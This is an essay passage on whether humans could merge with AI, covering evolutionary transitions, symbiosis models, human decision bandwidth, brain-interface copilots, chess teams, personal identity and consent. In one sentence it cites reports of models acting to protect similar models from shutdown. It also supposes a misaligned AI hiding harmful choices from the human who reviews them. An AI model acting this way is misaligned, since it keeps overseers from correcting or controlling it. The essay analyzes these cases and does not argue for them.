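Rainey worries most about who would control the information passed from parent to child. He doubts it could ever be free of outside influence. In the worst case, he warns, a political, cultural or religious group would impose algorithms that steer people's behavior towards its own goals. The kind of law he describes would give such a group access to every family.

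### From personal devices to shared systems

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, extended the idea in a PNAS opinion article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Its opening, which Bownds (2025) reprints on a blog under the same title, describes one AI system spread throughout society. The system would not reproduce, but competition and economic pressure would favor it for its ability to coordinate people, and it would probably modify its own code. People would shape the system while it increasingly shaped them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarizes a possible division of labor in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the informational hub. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary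 individual?* (2025) refers more bluntly to humans as "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many of life's great transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more complex and stable organisms resulted. This is true, but it describes the whole organism, and we can't infer from the eukaryotic cell's stability whether becoming a mitochondrion was good for the bacterium.

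In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers components that a lineage generates itself. Most transitions in individuality join lineages that began apart, but AI came out of human societies. Biology has a few parallels, such as some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that escaped the body in which they arose and now spread from animal to animal as separate lineages. Rainey suggests that something produced within a lineage could instead become part of how that lineage reproduces, and that people might miss the change because the new part had always looked like a tool.

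He distinguishes three possibilities for AI. A large system that doesn't reproduce could change which people thrive. AI systems that copy themselves and vary could evolve as partners of humans. Or children could inherit AI from their parents, as in his 2023 proposal. He now says that a system without offspring would stay largely outside full evolutionary individuality unless the human-AI combination itself reproduced. This is an important limit on the PNAS article's account, because the most familiar AI of 2026 doesn't reproduce.

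Rainey's most realistic example may be a business. Companies compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. Markets would then favor the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system. Rainey adds that the lineage that starts a transition is not guaranteed to end up in command. Even though humans invented AI, they could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

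### Reasons to doubt a human transition

McShea, a biologist at Duke University, doubts that human societies have become individuals in the way that ant colonies have. People belong to a family, a workplace and a tennis club at once, so a society lacks the clear boundary that selection would need. Societies mostly persist or grow and seldom produce offspring societies. People specialize through behavior and can usually change jobs, whereas the specialized members of a colony often have different bodies. McShea also sees little evidence of a complexity drain in humans. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* similarly argues that the members of a society can become inseparable without the society being able to reproduce itself.

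Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) introduced the journal issue in which Rainey and McShea both published with *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*. They put McShea last to stress that the field is "still largely speculative", and they present him as believing that a human transition has not happened, is not happening and is unlikely soon. But McShea takes no strong stand on whether societies have made a transition, and he leaves aside the possibility that one is under way but unfinished.

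His argument is about societies, but the point about boundaries also applies to people paired with AI. A person may use several AI systems in a day while one system serves millions of people, so nobody could say which person and which AI make up a unit. Rainey's proposed law would solve this problem by assigning each person a device. The objection therefore counts against the claim that a transition has already begun, but it doesn't show that governments couldn't start one.

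### A model of dependence without benefit

Even if people and AI did become one unit, it would remain open who benefited. Lynch and colleagues address this for microbes in a preprint from July 2026. They start with two species that already cannot live apart and ask what evolution does to them next. The symbiont, which lives inside the host, has a trait *s*. When *s* is positive it provides for the host, and when *s* is negative it takes from the host. The host has a trait *h*, which is positive when the host takes from the symbiont and negative when it gives. The fitness of each, meaning its relative success in leaving descendants, is:

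host fitness = exp(α*s* + δ*h*)

symbiont fitness = exp(−(β*s* + ε*h*))

The Greek letters say how strongly each trait affects each partner, and exp is the exponential function, which equals 1 when the quantity in the brackets is zero. A fitness of 1 is the baseline, at which the partners depend on each other but neither trait gives or takes anything. If all four coefficients are 0.01, the formulas give these results:

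| Symbiont trait *s* | Host trait *h* | Host fitness | Symbiont fitness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Each takes from the other, and neither gains |
| −30 | −30 | 0.55 | 1.82 | The symbiont exploits the host |
| 30 | 30 | 1.82 | 0.55 | The host exploits the symbiont |

In the top row, the host loses 0.3 in the exponent to the symbiont and wins 0.3 back. Both species have changed a great deal and neither can leave, but neither is better or worse off than at the start. Lynch and colleagues call this a stalemate and find that it often occurs. The formulas allow the middle row, but a host in the model would not evolve to *h* = −30, because hosts that take more leave more offspring, so *h* always evolves upwards.

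When the coefficients are equal, the two fitnesses always multiply to 1, so one partner can gain only if the other loses. The partners can both gain when the coefficients are unequal. For example, if δ and β are 0.02 while α and ε stay at 0.01, the traits in the top row give both partners a fitness of about 1.35. Each then takes something worth more to itself than to the other, much as in trade.

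Whether the symbiont evolves to help or to exploit depends on two opposing pressures. Inside a host, symbionts that take more crowd out those that take less. Among hosts, those with greedy symbionts leave fewer offspring. When mutations are rare enough not to interfere with one another, the symbiont evolves to help only if

*N*α > β(2*Nm* + *K*),

where *N* is the number of hosts, *K* is the number of symbionts in each host, and *m* is the chance per generation that a host takes in a symbiont from outside. Suppose α and β are equal and each host carries 100 symbionts. If hosts pass symbionts only to their own offspring, *m* is zero, and any population of more than 100 hosts is enough. If every host takes in one outsider per generation, *m* is 1 and the right-hand side is always larger, so the symbiont evolves to exploit however many hosts there are. A symbiont that can move to another host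 has less to lose when its present one does badly.

Such movement, which biologists call horizontal transfer, therefore favors exploitation. So do a small host population, a large number of symbionts per host, and stronger selection on symbionts than on hosts. Fast mutation and fast turnover also favor it because they give the symbiont more rounds of change in each host generation. So does a symbiont's ability to alter its host to hold more symbionts.

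The model shows that dependence can become complete without producing any benefit. It cannot show that mutualism is rare in nature, because it assumes that any gain a trait brings one partner is an equal loss to the other. Lynch and colleagues also accept that some pairs, such as sap-feeding insects and their bacteria, live in ways that neither partner could alone.

### Which partner AI resembles

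Lynch and colleagues don't discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an inference. At first sight, AI resembles the symbiont and meets several conditions that favor exploitation. Humans do the reproducing, and AI spreads horizontally, since a developer can send a new version to millions of people who did not inherit it from anyone. A generation of AI models lasts months, while a human generation lasts decades. Developers also have reasons to keep versions that hold people's attention or bring in money, whether or not those versions serve users well.

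Oddly, Rainey's law would have the opposite effect. An AI that passed only from parent to child could spread only if the family did well, like a symbiont inherited only within its host's line. But this holds only if nobody outside the family can alter the AI, and Rainey fears such interference most.

In other respects AI resembles the host. If AI handled the information while people supplied energy and offspring, people would have the mitochondrion's role and AI would have the nucleus's. The biology doesn't determine which comparison to use, because in a cell the same partner contains and governs the other, while in a merger with AI one party could contain the other but be governed by it.

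The analogy also fails in more basic ways. Most AI systems spread because people choose to copy them, so an exploitative AI would often serve its owner's interests. Natural selection has no foresight, whereas people can predict a bad outcome and redesign the system or ban it. Lynch and colleagues can't see how a symbiont could force its host to evolve to serve it, because the hosts' success determines which symbionts survive. But a company run through AI could do this to its staff by choosing whom to hire. Finally, biological fitness counts descendants, which is not what people usually mean by being better off. Contraception, for example, lowers a person's fitness but has improved many lives.

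### Three tests of absorption

The biology suggests three things to check in any merger. The first is whether a party is better off than it would be under a stated baseline. The baseline matters because a codependent party will always do badly if it leaves now, even if joining was bad for it. Lynch and colleagues start from partners that are already locked together, so judging whether the association was ever worthwhile would require comparing it with life before. It also matters who is supposed to benefit, since a species can multiply while its members suffer.

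The second is whether the party can leave and still function. The third is whether it has its own interests and can still steer the whole toward them. A party that can neither leave nor steer has been absorbed. Whether it benefits is a separate question, because a party could benefit from being absorbed.

| Case | Better off? | Able to leave? | Do its own interests still steer? | Absorbed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
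| Mitochondria | Unclear, compared with free-living ancestors | No | No | Yes |
| Domesticated animals | More numerous, but often with worse lives | Some can | Very little | Many, but not all |
| Federation with a right of secession | Varies by member | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annexation | Possibly richer | No | Only if its people get a real say | Usually |
| Smartphone user | Usually, compared with life before phones | Yes, at a cost | Mostly | No |

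Mitochondria can have something like separate interests without controlling the cell. Rainey notes that if offspring inherited mitochondria from both parents, harmful variants could spread at the cell's expense. Inheritance from one parent largely keeps those separate interests from affecting the whole.

The same distinction applies to domesticated animals. Farming has greatly increased the number of chickens, but a hen in a cramped cage gains nothing from the size of her species. She couldn't survive in the wild, and breeders decide what her descendants will be like. A house cat is more independent, because many cats can live without an owner and most have some influence over the household. A failed merger could therefore leave humans less independent than the house cats to which Musk compared unmerged humans.

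The two political cases show that wealth alone doesn't determine whether a union is a symbiosis or an absorption. An annexed province may grow richer than it was as a country, but if its people can neither leave nor influence the government, its gains depend on what others decide. If they receive full voting rights, they still can't secede, but they have some influence over the state, and the annexation is no longer a complete absorption. In a federation with a right of secession, a member remains a separate party even if it repeatedly loses votes, provided it can use that right. A member that has given up its currency, courts and army may be unable to leave in practice, even though it is legally allowed to.

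A smartphone user also has a right to give up her phone, but that right becomes harder to exercise as banks and employers come to expect her to have one. She depends on it heavily in some respects and only slightly in others. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, distinguishes five levels of integration, from occasional use of a tool to a system in which person and AI jointly maintain and revise the same memories. Shi notes that a navigation system can become indispensable while remaining outside the user's mind, and finds no evidence that anyone has reached the highest level. The user still sets most of her own goals, although the makers of her apps influence some of them. Under Rainey's law she would lose the right to give the device up, and whether her interests still guided the arrangement would depend largely on who could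 edit what the device passed on to her children.

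## What would become of the human part of a merged mind

A person who joined her mind to an AI could lose her say in what the combined mind did, and she could also cease to exist. Either could happen without the other, since she might survive inside a system she could not influence, or the system might keep carrying out her wishes after she was gone.

### How much a person can decide

A person's say in a merged mind depends partly on how quickly people can decide anything. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The two Caltech neuroscientists collected measurements from most of a century and worked out how many different things each person could have done in the time available, ignoring variation that made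 no difference to the task.

A typist who produces 120 words a minute types about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so she transmits about 10 bits a second. Striking a key harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister said that such a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one takes about 10 bits.

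People also take in information at roughly ten bits a second, so slow fingers don't explain the figure. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube before he covered his eyes. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so he took in just under 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a deck of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18, and another who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed only 5. The same survey lists 39 bits a second for speech and up to 50 for recognizing objects, so ten is a rough figure. Angle, who runs the brain implant company Paradromics, describes the limit as less than 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

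Zheng and Meister argue that people feel they take in far more than this because they can point their eyes at any part of a scene, which makes all of it look sharp. They add that people with photographic memories, if they existed, would win every memory contest. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and a person would steer a merged mind mainly through conscious choices.

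Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. They can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, which Musk hopes a faster link would release. Zheng and Meister call his belief an illusion and predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Jiang also expects the gains from better interfaces to tail off, because the brain evolved to control a body with slow muscles. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while the rhythms of their activity stayed much the same. This is a reason to suspect a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit lies.

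If a merged mind settled 1,000 choices every second and each took 10 bits, it would need 10,000 bits a second. If its human part supplied 10 of those bits, she could directly specify 0.1 percent of what it decided. Over a 16-hour waking day, the system would make 57.6 million choices, and she would make 57,600 of them. At 50 bits a second her share would still be only 0.5 percent, and an interface that made her ten times faster than the typist would raise it to 1 percent.

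### Steering with few bits

A person can make only a small share of the choices and still have a great deal of control. People already specify very little of what their own bodies do. In Jiang's example, someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, while her nerves, muscles and sense of touch guide her fingers. Everyone would still regard her as the one in control.

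She could direct a merged mind in much the same way. A veto takes one bit, and picking one aim out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, which she can supply in a second. A 20-word instruction takes about ten seconds. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, propose a similar division of labor, in which people keep the goals and value judgments while AI recognizes patterns and explores alternatives.

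This reply assumes that the AI is aligned with her. A short instruction works only if the listener can fill in the rest, which people can do because they share a language, a history and a situation. In the merged mind, the other 9,990 bits each second have to come from the AI's training and what it has learned about her. They will match what she wanted only if the AI understands her aim and is trying to achieve it. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that alignment should come from designing the human and the AI as one system instead of controlling the AI from outside. But a system that leaves the goals to the human works only if the AI pursues those goals, so leaving them to her can't be what aligns the AI.

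She can veto only the choices she reviews, and she can review at most one in a thousand, so something has to select which one she sees. If a misaligned AI does the selecting, it could keep the harmful choices away from her. Even an honest AI would make another thousand choices in the second she took to veto one, and some of them might depend on the one she vetoed.

Her aims might also stop being her own. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that AI can influence people before they begin to think consciously, by affecting what they notice and how they see their options. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for handing over one's judgment without reflection. Counting bits can't detect this, because a person who approves whatever the system suggests supplies as many bits as one who thinks for herself.

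A better test than the share of choices a person specified is whether the system would have acted differently if she had wanted something else, and whether she could have come to want it without the system's permission. Someone who specified 0.1 percent of the choices could pass, and someone who specified half could fail if the system had chosen which half to leave to her.

### Brain interfaces with an AI copilot

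Some brain interfaces already let the user supply a goal while AI does much of the work of reaching it. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested one at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. It reads electrical activity through a cap on the scalp, so it needs no surgery. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralyzed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The participants moved a cursor to eight targets on a screen and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked places on a table.

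The cap might have picked up eye movements instead of intentions. To prevent this, the researchers trained the decoder on a task in which a prompt such as "Left Leg" appeared at places on the screen unrelated to the movement it named, so a decoder that relied on where people were looking would have done badly.

*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that with the copilot, the three unimpaired participants reached targets 2.1 times as fast on average, and the paralyzed man 3.9 times as fast. He could not complete the four-block task without the copilot, but with it he took about six and a half minutes. His success rate was 93 percent, which is consistent with 26 of the 28 blocks in his seven runs.

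He did much worse on a simpler task, moving one block to one place. He succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other participants improved from 10 to 25 successes out of 32, from 3 to 8 out of 16, and from 12 to 30 out of 32. The rules probably explain much of the gap between his results on the two tasks. An attempt at the one-block task ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, while in the four-block task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

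The copilot for the arm inferred less than the word "intent" suggests. Its software searched the camera image for a "small cube" and a "cross", so the experimenters had specified in advance what a user might want. The user still steered the arm, but when it came within 2.54 centimeters of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down the block automatically.

In four of the paralyzed man's seven runs, an earlier version also scored the possible targets by their position and the direction he was steering, and acted only on the highest-scoring one. It once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. These errors are small, and Lee and colleagues kept them in the results, but they show that a system that guesses the user's goal can override what he is doing.

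The study had too few participants to show how well this would work for most paralyzed people. The researchers also tried the system for a day with two other people with paraplegia, but stopped because the cap did not pick up clear enough signals when these two tried to move their legs. The copilot clearly helped the man who could use it, since he gave up some control over the arm but gained more control over the blocks, which he cared about. Everyday life has no fixed list of blocks and crosses, so a copilot for everyday use would also have to decide which goals to consider.

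### Whether assisted actions feel like one's own

A user who succeeds with an AI's help may or may not feel that the success is hers. The evidence from people with implants is thin. In *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces*, Serino and colleagues (2022) studied one paralyzed man whose implant let him move his own arm by stimulating its muscles. They sometimes gave him feedback that contradicted the movement he had attempted. His sense of control depended on how well the feedback matched the attempt, and activity in his motor cortex varied with that sense of control.

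An earlier experiment is more relevant to copilots, though its participants wore caps and had no implants. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans and colleagues (2015) altered what people saw a brain-controlled device do. A mismatch between the decoded signal and the result usually made people feel less in control. But when the mismatch corrected a poor performance, people could feel very much in control, and larger corrections could strengthen that feeling.

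People may therefore credit themselves with what a machine did for them, as long as it did what they were trying to do. This helps patients who want assistance that doesn't feel alien, but it also means that someone merged with an AI could feel in charge while deciding very little. Before doctors removed her implant, one epilepsy patient felt that it had become part of her, although it only warned her of seizures.

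But people don't always want as much help as a machine can give. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which users preferred more control, even though a highly autonomous system can outperform direct control through a brain interface. Some users evidently value making decisions themselves as well as getting a good result.

### Human-computer chess teams

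Chess players have combined their own judgment with machine calculation since the 1990s. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines had removed his advantage in calculation.

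In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a computer could matter more than either the player's strength or the computer's. For a while, this was the standard example of people and computers doing better together than apart.

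Then the programs improved. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. There is no exact date when human partners stopped being useful. Mixed teams still did well in a 2014 tournament, but few such tournaments followed. In correspondence chess, where players may spend days consulting programs about a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

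A human partner who helps a program can become a hindrance as the program improves, even if she gets no worse herself. Suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 moves. Its human partner corrects half of them but also replaces two good moves with bad ones. The team makes 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 mistakes, so she helps. Now suppose the program improves and makes only two mistakes in 1,000 moves. If she still corrects half of them and spoils two good moves, the team makes 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 mistakes. The program would make only two on its own, so she would help most by not interfering.

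The same could happen to a person in a merged mind who kept the right to overrule its AI on how to get things done. As the AI improved, she would have less reason to overrule it, and she might sensibly stop altogether.

Chess can't tell us whether the person in a merged mind should also give up setting the goals, because the rules of chess set the goal. The AI could pursue the wrong aim very competently, and a person who played no useful part in its reasoning might still be the only one who could say what that reasoning was for. Her contribution would then be worth keeping only because the aims were hers, not because it made the system more efficient.

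### What it takes for a person to survive

You can set a merged mind's goals only if you survive the merger, and philosophers disagree about what survival requires. On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a later being is you if the right links of memory, intention and character connect it to you. On the bodily view, you are a living human animal and survive as long as it does, though some philosophers say only the brain has to survive. On the pattern view, which Kurzweil and many other advocates of uploading hold, you are the arrangement of information that your brain carries, and another material could carry it instead.

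| Case | Psychological view | Bodily view | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain interface that leaves the brain intact | Survives if memories, aims and character carry on | Survives | Survives if the pattern doesn't change too much |
| Gradual replacement of the brain | Survives if the links hold at every stage | Doubtful once little living brain remains | Survives if the parts preserve the pattern |
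| Upload that destroys the brain | Disputed, since the links no longer have their usual cause | Dies | Survives, but a second copy causes trouble |
| Fusion with another mind | Survives in part at most | Depends on what happens to the body | Neither original pattern remains whole |

On the bodily view, a woman whose implant had taken over all her decisions would have survived, because her body was still alive. She would also have been absorbed if she couldn't leave the merger.

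Suppose surgeons replace one nerve cell in a woman's brain with an artificial part that does exactly the same job, and she notices nothing. They replace another, and continue until her whole brain is artificial. No single replacement seems to kill her, which suggests that she may survive them all. Chalmers considered gradual uploading the safest kind for this reason.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the steps alone. Removing one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but removing all of them doesn't. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still having an intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, like a rope in which no single fiber runs the whole length.

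Suppose a woman keeps 99 percent of her direct links from each month to the next. Each month she is strongly connected to herself a month earlier, so the chain never breaks. But after ten years only 30 percent of the original links remain, and after thirty years less than 3 percent. Something similar happens to everyone who grows old, and most people think they survive it. They may be right, but a person of 30 still needn't care as much about a barely connected successor as about herself next year.

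Advocates also forecast more than the replacement described in the thought experiment. The surgeons' artificial parts did the same work as the cells they replaced, but in Kurzweil's forecast the artificial part keeps growing until it is much larger than the biological part. Even if exact replacement preserves a person, adding a thousand times as much new machinery might not.

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) turns Parfit's idea that survival comes in degrees into a measure. He designed it mainly for AI systems, which can copy, split and merge, but he applies it to people too. The measure divides a pattern into separate pieces of information and adds up those that a later being still carries. If several beings carry the same piece, they share the credit for it.

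Suppose a merged mind keeps 70 percent of the information that made a woman who she was, and nothing else carries it. On Hendrycks's measure, its connectedness to her is 0.7. If someone then starts running a back-up with the same 70 percent, the merged mind's score drops to 0.35, although nothing inside it has changed. Hendrycks deliberately divides the score among copies so that deleting one of many identical copies counts as a small loss. But it is odd that her survival in the merged mind should depend on whether a copy is running elsewhere.

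The measure also leaves out whatever else the merged mind contains. If 70 percent of her survived, the score would be 0.7 even if that part were a millionth of the whole and had little influence on it. So even a good measure of survival doesn't show whether the person who survives has any control over what the merged mind does.

Hendrycks hopes that shared memories and projects could give an AI a selfish reason to look after people, because part of its own pattern would depend on them. This would help with the alignment problem inside a merger, but only if AI systems come to care about connected beings in the way his theory recommends. He predicts that highly capable systems will, and cites early signs such as models acting to protect similar models from shutdown, though this is different from protecting people.

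### Parfit on fusion

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit imagined two people fusing into one and asked what would happen to their characters. Compatible traits could coexist, so if he liked the architect Palladio and the other person liked the painter Giotto, the new person could like both. Incompatible traits of equal strength would cancel out. If he hated red hair and always voted Labour, while the other loved red hair and always voted Conservative, the new person would be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

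Strict identity can't describe this outcome. If each of the two people were identical to the new one, they would have been identical to each other, but they were different people. It would be arbitrary to say that only one of them had survived. Parfit thought people needn't regard fusion as death, because much of what they care about could carry on in the new person. But he acknowledged that fusion could be worse than dividing into two people who each kept the original's whole character, since the fused person wouldn't be fully like either original.

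Parfit's floating voter came from a fusion of equals. He suggested that when opposing traits differ in strength, the stronger one would survive in a weakened form. Fusion with a much larger AI would therefore change the human's character far more than the AI's. Wherever the two disagreed, the human's preferences might disappear after only slightly changing the AI's. Such a merger could be gentle, and the human might remember her whole former life, but it would be hard to distinguish from absorption.

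Joining an AI that has no preferences or point of view would be more like acquiring a new ability than like fusing with someone. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences now or will in the future, so people might not know which kind of merger they were entering.

### Could merging end the person who chose it?

In *Artificial You* (2019) and in newspaper articles from the same year, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that someone who merges with AI to become smarter or live longer may be ending their own life. She argues mainly against the pattern view, roughly as follows.

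1. Advocates say that a person survives a merger because her pattern survives.
2. The purpose of enhancement is to change the pattern, and advocates don't say how much it can change before it belongs to someone else.
3. A computer could also run the same pattern twice. Two separate beings can't both be her, so having her pattern isn't enough to be her.
4. Advocates could add that the survivor must be physically continuous with her. But an upload is a transfer of information to another machine, so it would fail the added condition.
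5. Advocates therefore have no account on which a person clearly survives both radical enhancement and uploading.

Schneider thinks merging might be fatal. Because the nature of the self is so uncertain, she thinks people should be cautious and companies selling enhancements shouldn't settle the matter for their customers. She also worries that if artificial parts can process information without producing experience, replacing enough of the brain would leave a being that behaved like the customer but felt nothing. The woman in the gradual replacement case would say all was well whether or not she still felt anything, because her artificial parts would produce the same words.

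Parfit gives the best reply. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, producing two people with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both. Yet if only one half had survived, most of us would say that he had lived on, and it is hard to see how the survival of the other half could turn this into death. He concluded that what matters, rather than identity, is psychological connectedness and continuity. A person can have these with a being who isn't strictly her.

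This answers the third step well. A second copy may mean that the merged being isn't identical to the person who entered, but it takes away nothing she had reason to care about. Parfit's reply doesn't answer the second step, because if enhancement replaces most of her memories, aims and attachments, she loses what matters on his own account, even if we still call the result by her name. His reply also doesn't help if experience stops, since a successor that feels nothing can't enjoy the life she hoped to extend.

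Schneider's argument therefore has little force against modest mergers. A paralyzed man with an implant keeps his body, his memories and his plans. The argument is strong against mergers that are supposed to keep people level with superintelligence, because those would require a person to change enormously. The more a merger improves a person's abilities, the less clear it is that the same person has them afterward.

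### Many minds joined into one

The same difficulties arise when people merge with each other, and some proposals would use AI or artificial brain tissue to connect them. The two halves of an ordinary brain communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibers. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond to some things without the other knowing. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine the reverse operation, in which artificial connections join two brains as closely as the halves of one.

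Sotala and Valpola propose an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as seamlessly as the brain's own parts work with each other. At first it might only improve communication or let people share memories. As the brain aged, more of the person's memories and personality could move to the exocortex, until the brain's death was something like losing a damaged part. Linking one person's exocortex to another's would then join their minds. Sotala and Valpola suggest that the boundaries between persons might eventually loosen or become unnecessary.

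Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, are a rough natural parallel to a merged mind. A bridge of tissue connects their brains, and their family reports that each can see what the other sees. They still have different tastes and get into arguments. A single case can't establish much, but it suggests that two people can share experiences without becoming one person.

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2021) argues that group minds are plausible enough that people shouldn't dismiss them as science-fiction nightmares. It also argues that we should be open to values very different from our own, including ones on which individuality matters less, and that a hivemind society could be desirable in its own right and allow conscious beings to flourish. Much of what people already prize, such as intimacy and working closely together, involves weakening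 the barriers between them.

Openness to other values is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect a particular group mind to be good. A joined mind might be wise and happy, and its happiness might be worth a great deal, but it would not have made the people who formed it better off if they no longer exist. If they survive in part, as Parfit's view allows, each may have only a small stake in the result. In a fusion of a thousand equals, one member's unusual conviction would nearly vanish.

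Joining minds might not make them think faster. Meister told Scientific American that nobody knows why the brain can do only one thing at a time, and that having 1,000 thoughts in parallel would make human thinking less slow relative to the senses. A thousand separate people already have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and at 10 bits a second each, they make choices at a combined 10,000 bits a second. The halves of a normal brain share an enormous number of connections, yet a person still follows one train of thought. A thousand joined people might decide less than before if they also had only one. If they kept a thousand, it would be harder to say why they were one mind and not a thousand closely connected people.

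Separate minds also catch each other's mistakes. If five people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 84 percent of the time. If they share all their memories and impressions, they will tend to make the same errors, and voting will add little. A group mind might reason well enough to make up for this, but it would lose its most familiar source of criticism.

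Defenders could answer most of these objections by favoring loose connections. People might share perceptions or memories for an afternoon and then separate, keeping their own judgment and a realistic way out. That would be a partnership, and the case for trying it is much stronger than the case for a full merger. Leaving becomes harder as the connection deepens, because shared memories and aims no longer divide neatly among the people who brought them. Even if a fully joined mind had a right to split up, it might contain nobody who wanted to leave.

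## What would count as consent to merging

Anyone who agrees to a radical merger is deciding for a later person who may want different things and who, on some views of survival, will be someone else. Medicine and medical research have the best-developed rules for consenting to risky changes to one's body. Under those rules, consent is valid if people have the relevant information and the capacity to use it, are free of coercion and manipulation, and can withdraw.

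Capacity to consent means being able to understand the facts, weigh them and communicate a choice. Most adults would have it when they entered a merger, but it would be harder to check afterwards. Casey, a man with ALS who communicates through a brain implant, helped write Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. If researchers ask him whether he wants to keep the implant, his answer may well reach them through it. This matters little as long as the software only decodes what he is trying to say. If it also suggested what to say, the researchers would need a way to get a yes or no from him without using the implant.

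Coercion is the use of threats to get agreement, so a law that punished people for refusing an implant would be coercive. Illness can lead people to accept almost anything without anyone threatening them. Hannah Galvin, an Australian whose epileptic seizures had ended her hopes of becoming a ballet dancer, joined an implant trial at 22. Lawler (2023), in *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*, quotes her: "I would have done anything." Such desperation doesn't invalidate consent, since otherwise very ill people could never agree to treatment. But it does make researchers more responsible for what they offer. Pressure from competitors, which can also occur without threats, is harder to classify.

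### Choosing an experience that changes what you value

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices can't be made in the usual way. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and tell you they love it, but you can't know what it is like until you have done it, and by then you will have a vampire's tastes.

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, you compare how much you would value each outcome.
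2. You can't know what some experiences are like without having them, so you can't tell how much you would value them.
3. Some of these experiences also change what you value, so even a correct guess would leave open whether to judge by your present values or your later ones.
4. You therefore can't choose such an experience rationally in the usual way.

Brain implants can already affect patients' relationships and career plans, even when the treatment works. The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a 2006 French study of patients with brain stimulators. Two years after receiving them, 65 percent had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64 percent wanted to leave their careers, although their intellect was unchanged and their anxiety was no worse.

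The simplest reply to Paul is that people can learn from others' experience. A surgeon can tell a patient how often relationships fail after this operation, and the patient can consider that without knowing how it feels. But two people can react to the same device in opposite ways, and the first people to enter a new kind of merger will have no one to ask who has done it before. Everyone after them will have to rely on accounts from people the merger has changed.

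The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat their own future values as one more thing they are unsure about. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 50. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her merged self would rate the merged life at 90, and a 40 percent chance that it would rate it at 10. The average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58, so she should merge. But suppose she rates the merged life at only 20 by her present values. If she gives her present and future values equal weight, the average is (58 + 20) / 2 = 39, so she should refuse. The method lets her reason about the choice, but the answer depends on how much weight she gives to values she doesn't yet hold.

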